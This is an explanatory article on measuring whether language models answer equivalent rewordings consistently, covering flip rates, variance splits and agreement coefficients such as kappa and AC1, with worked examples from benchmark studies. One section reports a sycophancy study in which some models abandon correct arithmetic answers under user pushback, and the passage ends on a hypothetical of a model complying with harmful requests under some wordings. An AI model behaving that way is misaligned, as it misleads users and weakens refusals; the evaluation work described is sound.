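# Measuring how far a language model's behaviour stays the same across equivalent inputs

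## What partial invariance means and what must be sampled to see it

A large language model responds to a prompt, the text a user supplies, by producing one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and a sampling procedure picks one. People phrase the same question in many ways, and for most factual, mathematical or administrative questions the phrasing should not change the answer. A model is invariant to the extent that its behaviour stays the same when the form of the prompt changes but the request does not. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) write the ideal as f(x) = f(T(x)), where x is a prompt, T is a rewording that preserves its meaning and f is the model.

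Models usually fall somewhere between full invariance and none. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) tested 25 models as judges of other texts. Each judge graded the same item under two instructions that differed only in phrasing. When rating the coherence of summaries from one to five, the median judge gave the same rating both times for 76% of the summaries. Most of the disagreements were by a single point.

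### Wordings and response distributions

Equivalent inputs are prompts that differ in form but ask for the same thing, so the answer should not change. *Conformal Prediction with Paraphrase-Aware Scoring for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (Xin, Qiang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "What is the capital of France?" and "Which city serves as France's capital?" Each prompt in a set of equivalent inputs is called a wording.

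For a fixed wording w, the model gives each possible answer a with some probability p_w(a). These probabilities make up the response distribution for that wording. The notation f(x) omits this distribution because it assigns a single answer to each prompt. In principle, a prompt does have a single answer under greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token. But chatbots usually sample, so a user who sends the same prompt twice may get two different answers.

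Full invariance means that p_w(a) = p_v(a) for every answer a and every pair of wordings w and v. Invariance is absent between two wordings when no answer can occur under both, as when the model always says "yes" to one and always "no" to the other. Anything between these extremes is partial invariance. Both extremes are mainly theoretical limits. Two different prompts almost never produce exactly the same distribution, so Bellibatlu and colleagues treat the hypothesis of zero effect as false before anyone has collected data. Since a test with a large enough sample will reject that hypothesis for any model, the quantity left to measure is the size of the difference.

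### Four questions in two wordings

Suppose a model answers four yes/no questions, each in two wordings, with these probabilities of "yes".

| Question | Wording 1 | Wording 2 | Greedy answers | Chance that one sampled answer to each wording differs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 0.95 | 0.95 | yes, yes | 9.5% |
| Undecided | 0.60 | 0.60 | yes, yes | 48% |
| Reversed | 0.90 | 0.10 | yes, no | 82% |
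| Borderline | 0.55 | 0.45 | yes, no | 50.5% |

By the definition above, the model is fully invariant on two of the four questions, the steady one and the undecided one. A user who asks the undecided question twice has nearly an even chance of getting two different answers, but that chance is the same whether or not the wording changes. The model is not fully invariant on the other two questions. The wording almost determines the answer to the reversed question, and it has a small effect on the answer to the borderline question.

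Suppose a tester does not know the probabilities and draws one answer per wording. The last column gives the chance that the two answers differ, which is p(1 − q) + q(1 − p), where p and q are the two probabilities of "yes". The chances for the undecided and borderline questions are 48% and 50.5%, too close for the tester to tell the two apart. A single disagreement is also weak evidence of its cause. If the tester picks one of the four questions at random and gets a "yes" and a "no", there is a 30% chance that the question is steady or undecided, in which case the wording played no part.

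Greedy decoding removes the randomness of sampling, but it also hides the probabilities behind the answers. It gives "yes, no" for both the reversed question, where the probability shifts by 0.80, and the borderline question, where it shifts by 0.10. It also makes the model look as certain on the undecided question as on the steady one.

Estimating the distributions requires repeated answers to each wording, and the number needed depends on the gap between them. Ten answers per wording are plenty for the reversed question, where the tester can expect about nine "yes" answers under one wording and one under the other. Ten are far too few for the borderline question, because the standard error of the difference is about 0.22, more than twice the difference itself. A conventional test with an 80% chance of detecting that gap needs close to 400 answers per wording.

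### Wording and chance as separate sources

A raw count of disagreements mixes the effect of the wording with the random choice of tokens. Bellibatlu and colleagues separate the two by having a judge decide each item four times, twice under instruction A and twice under instruction B. The two A answers can differ only by chance, while an A answer and a B answer can also differ because of the wording.

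Two of their judges, rating coherence, show why this matters. Llama3-8b gave the same rating under both instructions for 67% of the summaries, and a version of DeepSeek V4 Flash did so for 63%. On the usual count they are about equally unstable. Yet when the identical instruction came round again, the Llama model repeated its rating every time and the DeepSeek model only 63% of the time. All of the first model's instability came from rewording. For the second, plain repetition was already enough to produce as much disagreement. (That does not prove the DeepSeek model insensitive to wording, since heavy noise can hide a wording effect.)

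Both judges ran at temperature zero, which is supposed to produce greedy decoding. Across all judges and tasks, agreement on identical prompts ranged from 0.63 to 1.00, and 24 of the 25 judges used that setting. Checking whether a judge is deterministic therefore requires running the same prompt again. The discussion of the same-prompt baseline explains how to use these repeated answers as a reference.

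Statisticians express the separation as a sum of variances. Let "yes" be the correct answer to all four questions, and score each answer 1 if correct and 0 if not. The total variance then splits into three parts:

variance between questions + variance between wordings of a question + variance between answers to one wording

For the four questions this is 0.034 + 0.041 + 0.156 = 0.231. Wording contributes about 18% of the total and chance about 68%. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) splits the variance for a fixed prompt into two parts, one from questions and one from repeated sampling. Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, split the variance between questions and altered prompts, but ran each prompt only once, so their prompt share includes the sampling variance. With many wordings like the two in the table, that design would give a prompt share of 85%. Romanou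 and colleagues acknowledge the problem and call their prompt share an upper bound. Their main result, that rewordings and typing errors account for up to half of a model's variance in correctness, should be read the same way.

How much chance matters also depends on what one scores. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) found that the prompt explained 36% of the variance in originality and repeated sampling 11%. For fluency, the number of ideas, the prompt explained 4% and repeated sampling 34%. A tester who draws one output per prompt would therefore see mostly real differences in originality but, leaving aside the choice of model, mostly noise in fluency.

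### The steps that all measures share

Every measure of invariance requires researchers to choose the wordings, check that they are equivalent, collect responses, convert the responses into a comparable form, compare them across wordings and aggregate over questions. Faghih and colleagues, for example, had GPT-4.1-mini reword questions from four benchmarks, discarded rewordings that shared 80% or more of their words with the original, and checked that the rest kept the original meaning. Thirteen models answered under deterministic decoding, which excludes sampling variation. Other models then labelled each answer to a factual question as correct, incorrect or not attempted. The researchers reported the share of questions on which the label for the original wording differed from the most common label across the set of wordings.

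The choice of wordings can affect the result more than the choice of model. In tests by Romanou and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.5 lost at most 0.4 percentage points of accuracy, averaged over six benchmarks, when another model paraphrased the questions. It lost 6.5 points from typos, stray spaces and similar damage to words. A claim that a model "is robust to rewording" should therefore specify which rewordings were tested. Xin and colleagues treat a rewording as a random draw from a population of paraphrases, which makes a handful of wordings a small sample with its own sampling error. Bellibatlu and colleagues use five templates per task and claim results only for those templates.

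Converting responses into a form that can be compared is a less noticeable step, but it matters just as much. A tester may reduce a response to a label, group it with others that mean the same, convert it to an embedding (a list of numbers that places similar texts close together), or score how much harm it would do. Even among labels, the number of categories affects the result. In *JudgeSense*, rewording lowered agreement on the five-point coherence scale by 18 percentage points more than repetition did. When the researchers merged the same ratings into high (4 or 5) and low (1 to 3), the difference fell to 7 points.

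The last step is to aggregate the gaps. In the four-question example, the gaps between the two wordings are 0, 0, 0.80 and 0.10. Their mean is 0.225, which doesn't describe any of the four. Taking the largest gap instead captures the change on the reversed question, but then a single bad wording can determine the whole result. Xin and colleagues face the same choice when they combine scores over paraphrases, and they note that the worst-case version is sensitive to low-quality paraphrases.

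### When the wordings are not equivalent

A tester asks a model, "Should citizens have the right to vote in national elections?" and then, "Should everyone have the right to vote in national elections?" The model says yes to the first and no to the second. Both answers are defensible, because "everyone" includes small children and tourists. But if the tester has listed the questions as equivalent, the result counts as a flip, which is a change of categorical answer between two equivalent inputs, and the tester wrongly marks the model as inconsistent. More sampling would not correct this error and would make the tester more confident in it.

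Such pairs occur in existing data. *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026) reuses a set of survey questions with paraphrases and screens out paraphrases that change the scope or strength of a question, such as "everyone" for "citizens" or "necessary" for "should". The screen kept 89 of 108 pairs. It is a fixed list of words, so it cannot replace having people read the pairs.

A worse case was one of several defects in the first version of *JudgeSense*, which the researchers withdrew after review. One template asked whether a response contained factual errors, while the others asked whether it was accurate, so "yes" meant opposite things. A judge that answered both correctly was recorded as contradicting itself. The fault became apparent because the measured flip rate was almost identical for every judge. Bellibatlu and colleagues concluded that a rate that does not vary with the model comes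 from the test. A uniform rate is therefore a useful warning sign, but it would not reveal a fault that affects some models more than others.

Researchers do not agree on how strict equivalence should be. Romanou and colleagues accept an edit if the expected answer stays the same and no necessary information is lost, and 99.8% of the cases they had judged met this standard. Faghih and colleagues asked annotators whether two questions "ask the exact same thing". The same edit can meet one standard and fail the other. One item in *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) asks which two terms describe weather, and a rewording turned the option "wind direction and amount of erosion" into a clause about how much erosion occurs and which way the wind blows. Both annotators objected that the question asked for terms. The rewording did not change whether the option was correct, so it would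 probably meet the looser standard.

For repeated measurements, *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) also requires that all variants have the same task, inserted content, answer format, level of reasoning and scoring method. Otherwise, the variance between prompts includes effects other than those of wording.

Alkaeed, Qayyum and colleagues (2026) point out in *Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?* that automatic checks based on textual similarity can miss a change in meaning, rating "patient has chest pain" and "patient denies chest pain" as close. They instead used two-way entailment, in which a separate model must find that the original implies the rewording and vice versa. Out of 2,000 candidate rewordings of medical questions, 1,776 passed. Two judge models and one clinician then reduced the number to 1,761.

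Faghih and colleagues repeated their analysis of grade-school arithmetic problems with a stricter check, in which a second judge model, GPT-5, also had to approve each rewording. They report that the pattern held, and for the weaker models it did. Llama-3 8B's answer to the original differed from its majority answer on 13.7% of questions before the stricter check and 13.1% after. The figure fell from 3.1% to 2.0% for GPT-4.1 and from 2.7% to 1.4% for GPT-4.1-mini. These are differences of about a dozen questions, and the stricter sets also had slightly fewer rewordings. Still, a few faulty rewordings can account for a larger share of the measured inconsistency when the model is more consistent.

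### Invariance, accuracy and confidence

Invariance measures whether a model's answers agree with one another, not whether they are correct, so a model that answers "yes" to every prompt is perfectly invariant but useless. Bellibatlu and colleagues acknowledge that a judge gets their top score even if it is wrong on every item, as long as it is wrong in the same way under both instructions.

Steady accuracy is not evidence of invariance. On TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite common misconceptions, Qwen-3 1.7B scored 16.9% both with its answers to the original wordings and with its majority answers across wordings. But Faghih and colleagues found that the original label differed from the majority label on 23% of the questions. The model gained as many correct answers under rewording as it lost, and switching from a wrong answer to no answer does not change accuracy.

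Confidence is a third quantity. In the four-question example, the model gives its preferred answer to the reversed question a probability of 0.90 under either wording, but the two preferred answers contradict each other. On the undecided question, it gives no answer a probability above 0.60, yet it is fully invariant. Across 16 models, Alkaeed and colleagues found that shifts in confidence were only weakly related to changes of answer. They measured confidence as the probability of the chosen option among the five offered.

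Their results on MedQA, a set of medical examination questions, show that consistency, confidence and accuracy need not go together. Qwen2.5-7B changed its answer on 7% of rewordings, the lowest rate of any model tested, and had an average confidence of 0.89, but it got 49% of the original questions right. The most accurate model, Qwen3-8B-Biomedical, got 72% right, but for 37% of the questions at least one rewording changed whether its answer was correct, the highest share in the study. The models ran in a compressed form to save memory; at full precision that share was 32%.

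## Flip rates, shown on reworded arithmetic problems

The simplest way to measure inconsistency is to ask every question in two wordings and calculate the flip rate, which is the share of questions on which the answer changes. The flip rate is easy to explain, and a tester can calculate it without access to the model's probabilities. But researchers use the term for several different counts, which can give quite different numbers for the same set of answers.

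The method predates chatbots. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) introduced CheckList, a set of tests for language software that borrows from software engineering. Its invariance tests make a change that should not affect the output and measure how often the output changes. For example, replacing one place name with another should not affect whether a sentence sounds positive. UC Irvine reported that models classified the sentiment of a passenger's thank-you message to an airline differently when "Chicago" was replaced with "Dallas".

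*Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models* (Elazar, Kassner and colleagues, 2021) applied the same idea to facts. Its ParaRel collection has 328 fill-in-the-blank sentence patterns for 38 relations, and a consistent model fills the blank the same way in every pattern for a relation. All the models tested had poor consistency, though it varied widely between relations. *Factual Consistency of Multilingual Pretrained Language Models* (2022) illustrates the method with "X was born in Y" and "X is originally from Y". These are not quite equivalent, since the answers might differ for someone who moved as a baby.

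### Right answers that became wrong

In *Fragile Reasoning*, Han, Rizk and Santosh (2026) measured flips on GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school word problems with numerical answers. They built 677 pairs, each consisting of an original problem and an altered copy with the same solution. In 341 pairs, they replaced the characters' names with others drawn at random. In the other 336, they reformatted the numbers, so "$5" became "5 dollars" and "60%" became "60 percent". They discarded any pair in which the change introduced an ambiguity.

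Three small open models, with seven or eight billion parameters each, solved both versions under greedy decoding. Han and colleagues counted a flip only when a model got the original right and the altered copy wrong:

flip(q, q′) = 1 if f(q) = a* and f(q′) ≠ a*, and 0 otherwise

Here q is the original problem, q′ is the altered copy, f gives the model's answer and a* is the correct answer.

| Model | Names changed | Number format changed | All pairs |
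|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 27.3% | 63.1% | 45.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 23.5% | 43.8% | 33.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 18.2% | 39.6% | 28.8% |

All three models flipped about twice as often when the number format changed as when the names changed. The two edits apply to different sets of pairs, so some of that gap could come from differences between the problems.

These percentages are out of all pairs, including those where the model got the original wrong and so could not flip. For Mistral-7B, 27.3% of 341 pairs and 63.1% of 336 add up to 305 flips, which is 45.1% of 677. Some researchers divide by the number of originals the model got right, which gives a higher rate. If Qwen2.5-7B had solved 80% of the originals, its rate would be 36% instead of 28.8%.

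Using all pairs as the denominator also allows a check on the results. If 63.1% of the number-format pairs went from right to wrong, Mistral-7B must have solved at least 63.1% of the originals and at most 36.9% of the altered copies. Its accuracy therefore fell by at least 26 percentage points, a large drop for a format change like "5 dollars".

Faghih and colleagues found much smaller effects than Han and colleagues on the same benchmark, even though they paraphrased whole problems. Qwen-2.5 7B solved 91.0% of their original problems and averaged 84.8% across wordings. Its answers to two randomly chosen wordings of a problem differed in correctness about 11% of the time. Han and colleagues changed only names and number formats, and this turned 28.8% of the same model's answers from right to wrong.

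The models may do worse on problems with "60 percent" than with "60%", but the scoring could also be causing the flips. For example, a scorer that compares text instead of numbers would mark "18 dollars" wrong when the answer key has "18". The main text of *Fragile Reasoning* doesn't give the accuracy on the original problems or the number of answers that went from wrong to right, both of which would help show which explanation is right. For now, the results are better evidence that such flips occur than of how common they are.

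### Which changes count as flips

When a model answers a reworded question, it can lose a right answer, gain a right answer, or replace one wrong answer with another. Let L, G and W be the shares of questions on which these changes happen. Han and colleagues report L. The symmetric flip rate counts every change of answer, so it equals L + G + W.

Results from Faghih and colleagues show how much the counts can differ. They compared GPT-4.1's label on the original wording of 405 TruthfulQA questions with its most common label across all wordings. Their percentages imply that the model lost 18 right answers and gained 13. On another six questions it switched between a wrong answer and no answer.

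| Measure | Formula | GPT-4.1 on TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|
| One-directional flip rate | L | 4.4% |
| Correctness flip rate | L + G | 7.7% |
| Symmetric flip rate | L + G + W | 9.1% |
| Change in accuracy | G − L | −1.2 points |

Faghih and colleagues report the two directions as conditional rates. GPT-4.1 lost 5.8% of the answers it had right and gained 13.5% of those it did not. The model started with 309 right answers and only 96 others, so it lost more answers (18) than it gained (13), even though the percentages make rewording look more helpful than harmful.

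Losses and gains can also cancel exactly, as they did for Qwen-3 1.7B on TruthfulQA. On 144 problems from MATH-500, a harder mathematics benchmark, GPT-4o lost seven right answers and gained seven others. Its accuracy was therefore the same even though 14 results changed, and counting changes in only one direction would miss half of them.

A one-directional rate also depends on which wording the tester treats as the original. In the four-question example, the greedy answer is "yes" to all four questions in wording 1, but only to the steady and undecided questions in wording 2. If "yes" is always correct, the one-directional flip rate is 50% with wording 1 as the original and zero with wording 2 as the original. The symmetric flip rate is 50% in both cases.

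Singling out one wording sometimes makes sense, for example when a model may have seen the published version of a benchmark during training. If memorisation explained the results, rewording should mostly turn right answers into wrong ones. Faghih and colleagues found that many wrong answers also became right, and they conclude that memorisation cannot fully explain the results. L alone could not have shown this. Some losses are expected even without memorisation. If a model gets a random half of the wordings of every question right, rewording will lose it about half of its original right answers, whichever wording is treated as the original.

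### Measures for more than two wordings

When each question has several wordings, the answers can be summarised in more than one way. Suppose a model answers six arithmetic problems, each in four wordings labelled A to D.

| Problem | Correct | A | B | C | D | Pairs of wordings that agree | Share of most common answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | 18 | 18 | 18 | 18 | 6 of 6 | 100% |
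| 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 6 | 3 of 6 | 75% |
| 3 | 70 | 70 | 60 | 70 | 70 | 3 of 6 | 75% |
| 4 | 54 | 45 | 54 | 54 | 45 | 2 of 6 | 50% |
| 5 | 20 | 24 | 24 | 24 | 24 | 6 of 6 | 100% |
| 6 | 64 | 60 | 32 | 48 | 60 | 1 of 6 | 50% |

The model gets three of the six problems right with wording A and three with wording B, so its accuracy is the same. But its answers differ on problems 3, 4 and 6, so the symmetric flip rate is 50%.

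Pairwise agreement extends this comparison to every pair of wordings. Here 21 of the 36 pairs (58%) agree, and the remaining 42% is the symmetric flip rate averaged over pairs. Faghih and colleagues use a similar measure, 1 − Σp², where p is the share of a question's wordings that get a given label. This is the chance that two wordings drawn at random get different labels, when the same wording can be drawn twice. For problem 2 it gives 37.5%, although half of the pairs of different wordings disagree. Multiplying by k/(k − 1), where k is the number of wordings, removes the difference.

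The share of the most common answer is simpler. Flouro and Chadwick (2026), in *Hallucinations Live in Variance*, call it Paraphrase Consistency at k:

PC@k = (number of wordings that get the most common answer) / k

They decode greedily and average over questions. The average for the six problems is 75%. Problems 4 and 6 both score 50%, even though the model alternates between two answers on problem 4 and gives three different ones on problem 6. Pairwise agreement differs, at 33% for problem 4 and 17% for problem 6.

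PC@k can never be zero, because at least one wording always gets the most common answer. With two wordings, it can't fall below 0.5. Suppose a model gives one answer to 60% of all possible wordings of a question and a second answer to the rest. Its PC@k will average 0.76 with two wordings and 0.65 with ten, and will approach 0.60 as the number grows. Scores for different values of k are therefore not comparable.

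The score also depends on when two answers count as the same. Flouro and Chadwick report an average score of 0.30 for Qwen3-0.6B on GSM8K, using ten paraphrases of each of 50 problems. For the same model and benchmark, Faghih and colleagues found that the most common number made up an average of 0.67 of the answers. The figure was 0.84 when they looked only at whether each answer was correct. The two teams used different paraphrases, but some of the disagreement Flouro and Chadwick measured probably concerns how the model wrote its answer, since they remark that it "scatters across answer formats".

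Flouro and Chadwick developed the compression method, and their main claim is that removing about a third of the model's parameters raised its average PC from 23.8% to 55.9%. Two further tests, with 50 prompts each, did not show a similar gain. The compressed model barely improved on arithmetic, from 0.296 to 0.316, and fell from 0.440 to 0.232 on facts.

They also give an example of a bad answer with a high score. Asked for the largest planet, the original model gave answers including Jupiter, Neptune and Saturn, and had a PC of 0.20. The compressed model answered "the sun" six times out of ten and had a PC of 0.60.

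### Requiring every wording to agree

A stricter measure is the share of questions on which all wordings get the same answer. In the table, these are problems 1 and 5, or 33%. Adding wordings can lower this score but never raise it, because a single deviation fails the question. Three of the six problems pass with wordings A and B alone, three still pass when C is added, and two pass when D is added as well.

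If a model gives its usual answer to 95% of a question's wordings, the chance that it gives that answer to all k wordings in a random sample is 0.95^k, which is 90% for two wordings, 77% for five, 60% for ten and 36% for twenty. The expected pairwise agreement stays at about 90% for any sample size. An all-agree score is therefore hard to interpret unless the tester also reports the number of wordings.

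Faghih and colleagues report the reverse of this score, the share of questions with at least two different labels. It was 47.6% for Qwen-3 0.6B on GSM8K, with an average of 8.4 paraphrases per problem. Their other measures give much lower figures for the same answers. The original answer differed in correctness from the majority on 17.7% of the problems, and two randomly drawn wordings of a problem received different labels 23% of the time.

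A tester who knows the right answers can also ask how often the model is right in every wording and how often it is right in at least one. For the six problems, these shares are 17% and 67%. Here are some of the results from Faghih and colleagues on TruthfulQA:

| Model | Right in every wording | Right in the original wording | Right in at least one wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 58.5% | 76.3% | 85.7% |
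| GPT-4o | 40.2% | 56.6% | 72.2% |
| Qwen-3 4B | 16.9% | 35.7% | 63.0% |

Faghih and colleagues interpret the last column as knowledge that the model has but does not always retrieve. They argue that a model is unlikely to guess a correct free-form answer. That argument is strong for an obscure name or date but weaker when a question has only a few plausible answers. A model that sometimes gives the fact and sometimes a popular misconception will probably give the fact at least once in nine attempts. Extra wordings can only raise the last column and lower the first, so the gap between them also depends on how many paraphrases the researchers used.

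Across the four benchmarks, larger models were generally more consistent, and so were models that reasoned at length before answering. But on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, four of the six Qwen-3 models changed their label more often with reasoning than without it.

Qwen-2.5 7B had the lowest flip rate on SimpleQA, with its original and majority labels differing on 1.8% of questions, but it had declined to answer 97% of the questions. When a model uses one label almost all the time, its original and majority labels will rarely differ, and agreement coefficients are designed to correct for this.

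### Spread in accuracy across wordings

Another approach is to compare accuracy across wordings instead of individual answers. In the six-problem table, accuracy is 50% for A and B, 67% for C and 33% for D, which gives a standard deviation of 12 percentage points. But this comparison misses answer changes that cancel out, such as those between A and B.

Choi (2025), in *RoParQ*, avoids that problem by measuring the spread within each question. Two language models each paraphrase a multiple-choice question, which gives three wordings including the original. The model under test answers each wording with the options in eight different orders, so that each wording has its own accuracy. Choi takes the standard deviation of the three accuracies, averages it over all questions and converts it to a score called XParaCon:

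XParaCon = −log₂(average standard deviation)

Each additional point means the average spread is half as large, and a model with no spread would have an infinite score. The formula also works for the six-problem table, where each wording has one answer, so its accuracy is 0 or 1. The standard deviations for problems 1 to 6 are 0, 0.43, 0.43, 0.50, 0 and 0. They average 0.23, so XParaCon is about 2.1. Problem 6 counts as perfectly consistent because the model got it wrong in every wording, even though it gave three different answers.

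On Choi's mathematics questions, Mistral-7B had an accuracy of 34% and an XParaCon of 2.73, while Llama-3.1-8B had an accuracy of 74% and an XParaCon of 1.92. A program that guessed at random among five options would score about 3, because its accuracy would be close to 20% for every wording. Mistral-7B's higher score is therefore weak evidence that it is less sensitive to phrasing than Llama-3.1-8B.

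The choice of questions also put Llama-3.1-8B at a disadvantage, because Choi selected questions on which this model was already known to be inconsistent. Choi kept those that it answered correctly in all eight option orders for only one or two of the three wordings.

Training can also raise XParaCon while lowering accuracy. Choi fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B to check its answer against a paraphrase of the question. The model's XParaCon on the mathematics questions rose to 2.32, but its accuracy fell from 74% to 69%. Readers who see both numbers are less likely to mistake such a change for a pure improvement. *How often are errors in natural language reasoning due to paraphrastic variability?* (2024) plots accuracy and consistency on separate axes.

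### Shifts that do not produce a flip

In the four-question example, the reversed question and the borderline question each count as one flip, although rewording changes the probability of "yes" far more on the reversed question. A large shift can also produce no flip. If rewording lowered the probability of "yes" from 0.95 to 0.55, the greedy answer would still be "yes", even though the shift is four times as large as on the borderline question.

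A flip rate therefore depends partly on how many test questions were already close calls for the model. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, measured this dependence in cases where a user disputes the model's answer. Such pushback is not an equivalent input, because it adds the information that the user disagrees, and reconsidering may be the right response. But their method, SycoLens, addresses the same difficulty in interpreting flips.

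SycoLens replays a question and the model's answer, adds one line of pushback and asks for the answer again. A control replay leaves out the pushback, and the effect of the pushback is the difference between the two flip rates. Huang and Zhang used 240 short moral scenarios and first drew 21 answers to each to see how divided a model was. Across ten models, a fairly confident opposing opinion raised the flip rate by about 40 percentage points more when at least four of the 21 answers were in the minority than when all 21 agreed. Claude Sonnet 5's flip rate rose by 92 points on its ten most divided scenarios, compared with 26 points over the whole set. A test set with more divided scenarios would have made the same model look much less stable.

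### Direction and size

Huang and Zhang also gave six models arithmetic tasks, where a changed answer could be a correction or a mistake. Under the same kind of pushback, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was 51 percentage points more likely to abandon a wrong answer than a right one, whereas Claude Haiku 4.5 was 16.5 points more likely to abandon a right answer than a wrong one. Sonnet 4.6 often redid the calculation. It showed written working in 15% of its replies without pushback, and in at least 70% under four of the six politely worded challenges. When Haiku 4.5 replied to the opposing opinion without written working, it changed its answer 98% of the time.

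A single flip rate would count both models' changes the same way. The same problem arises with equivalent inputs, and reporting L and G separately solves it when the correct answer is known. For questions without a correct answer, a tester can still report which answer replaced which. If a model that screens loan applications changes 5% of its decisions when someone rewords the form, it matters whether most of those changes are from approval to refusal or whether they are evenly split between the two directions.

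A flip rate doesn't depend on how far apart the two answers are. A change from 18 to 17 counts as one flip, and so does a change from 18 to 1,800. In GPT-4.1's results, the six changes that involved no right answer were all between a wrong answer and no answer. A user may act on a wrong answer, but knows to look elsewhere when the model gives none.

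## Agreement coefficients, shown on data extracted from hospital discharge summaries

Agreement coefficients measure chance-corrected agreement, meaning agreement beyond what two independent labellings with the same label frequencies would reach. Researchers developed them for human raters, such as two doctors who read the same X-rays. A tester can apply them to a language model by treating each wording of the prompt as a rater.

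### Three prompts as three raters

In *Measuring the sensitivity of LLM-based structured extraction*, Murin (2026) had a model fill in 17 fields for each discharge summary, the note a hospital writes when a patient leaves. The fields included whether the patient had an acute kidney injury, lived alone or had a referral to cardiac rehabilitation. Each field had three possible values: "yes", "no" if the note explicitly ruled the item out, and "not documented" if the note did not mention it.

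Murin used three prompts that asked for the same fields. Prompt A described the task in prose, prompt B told the model to quote the relevant passages before filling in the fields, and prompt C was a questionnaire. Two OpenAI models, gpt-5.4-nano and the larger gpt-5.4, processed the same 1,500 notes with all three prompts. Nobody had labelled the notes by hand, so the study measures stability, not accuracy.

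For each field, Murin calculated Cohen's kappa between every pair of prompts, which gives 51 kappas per model. Kappa combines the observed agreement p_o, the share of notes that get the same value from both prompts, with the chance agreement p_e:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e), where p_e = Σ a_c b_c

Here a_c and b_c are the shares of notes that the first and second prompts label c. If the two prompts' labels were independent, both would give label c to a share a_c b_c of the notes, and summing these shares over all labels gives p_e. The numerator is the agreement beyond chance, and the denominator is its maximum possible value. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement at chance level and negative below that.

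Suppose prompts A and B give these values for one field in 100 notes.

| | B: yes | B: no | B: not documented | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: yes | 14 | 0 | 2 | 16 |
| A: no | 0 | 8 | 5 | 13 |
| A: not documented | 2 | 4 | 65 | 71 |
| Total | 16 | 12 | 72 | 100 |

The prompts agree on 14 + 8 + 65 = 87 notes. Chance agreement is 0.16 × 0.16 + 0.13 × 0.12 + 0.71 × 0.72 = 0.552, mostly because both prompts often give "not documented". Kappa is (0.87 − 0.552) / (1 − 0.552) = 0.71. Nine of the 13 disagreements are between "no" and "not documented". Merging those two labels raises observed agreement to 96%, chance agreement to 73% and kappa to 0.85.

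Murin's results follow a similar pattern. The median kappa was 0.69 for the small model and 0.68 for the large one. When Murin merged "no" and "not documented", the medians rose to 0.81 and 0.91. When the small model processed a larger set of 6,500 notes, 69% of the disagreements were between "no" and "not documented", and only 2% were between "yes" and "no". Answers to the different prompts mostly agreed on whether a patient had a condition, but often differed on whether the note ruled it out or didn't mention it.

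Merging labels can only remove disagreements, so it cannot lower raw agreement. But it also raises chance agreement, which can lower kappa. Kappa fell on a few fields, including the one for do-not-resuscitate orders.

The two models' medians were nearly equal, but their kappas differed widely on some fields. Kappa for cognitive impairment was 0.42 higher with the large model, while kappa for kidney injury was 0.40 lower. After the merger, the kidney-injury kappa was 0.06 higher with the large model. Murin attributes this kind of reversal to a sharp rise in the small model's kappa, but such a rise would have widened the small model's lead. The large model's kappa must have risen by about 0.46 more than the small model's, so the inconsistency in separating "no" from "not documented" on this field came mainly from the large model.

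### What each coefficient assumes about chance

All agreement coefficients compare observed agreement with a chance level, but they define chance differently. Cohen's kappa assumes that each rater has their own label frequencies and assigns labels independently of the other rater.

Fleiss' kappa works for any number of raters. Its observed agreement is the pairwise agreement used for flip rates, averaged over items. Its chance agreement is Σ p_c², where p_c is the proportion of all raters' labels that are c. This formula assumes that every rater draws labels from the same distribution.

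The choice between Cohen's and Fleiss' kappa matters when one wording produces a label much more often than another. Suppose a model answers "yes" to 90 of 100 questions in one wording, and in the other answers "yes" to 50 of those 90 and "no" to all the others. The answers agree on 60 questions. Cohen's chance agreement is 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.50, so kappa is 0.20. Fleiss' method pools the answers, of which 70% are "yes", so chance agreement is 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58 and kappa is 0.05. Cohen's kappa is higher because its chance agreement uses each wording's own rate of "yes". But a drop from 90% to 50% "yes" is a failure of invariance, so the pooled version is usually better for comparing wordings.

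Krippendorff's alpha measures disagreement instead:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

D_o is the average distance between two labels for the same item, and D_e is the average distance between any two labels in the pool. For unordered labels, the distance is 0 if they match and 1 if they don't. Alpha then equals Fleiss' kappa apart from a small correction for sample size. Alpha also allows missing labels, which is useful when a model gives no valid answer to some wordings, and it can use other distances for ordered labels or numbers.

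Weighted kappa extends Cohen's kappa to ordered labels and keeps its assumption about chance. Each disagreement gets a weight w that grows with the distance between the two labels, often the square of that distance:

κ_w = 1 − (Σ w × observed share) / (Σ w × share expected by chance)

Suppose a model rates 120 summaries from 1 to 3 under two different wordings, using each rating 40 times each time, and the ratings match for 80 summaries. Unweighted kappa is 0.50. Kappa weighted by squared distance is 0.75 if all the mismatches are by one point and 0 if they are all between 1 and 3. Murin did not use weights, because "not documented" is not a midpoint between "yes" and "no". Weights can also represent harm instead of distance, as discussed under severity scores.

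AC1, which the statistician Kilem Gwet proposed, assumes that raters know the answer to most items and guess on the rest, and that only guesses can agree by chance. It uses the same formula as kappa but a different chance agreement:

p_e = Σ p_c (1 − p_c) / (q − 1)

Here q is the number of possible labels and p_c is again the pooled share of label c. This chance agreement is highest when all labels are equally common and close to zero when one label dominates. Using AC1 in effect assumes that most items were easy when the distribution is lopsided. That may be reasonable for doctors, but it could be wrong for a model that refuses 99% of requests, because the model might have a small chance of complying with each request rather than being certain to refuse most of them.

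### When almost all the answers are the same

Suppose a tester sends a model 1,000 harmful requests, each in two wordings. The model complies with 10 requests in each wording, but only 2 requests get compliance in both. It therefore complies with 16 requests in only one wording and refuses the remaining 982 both times.

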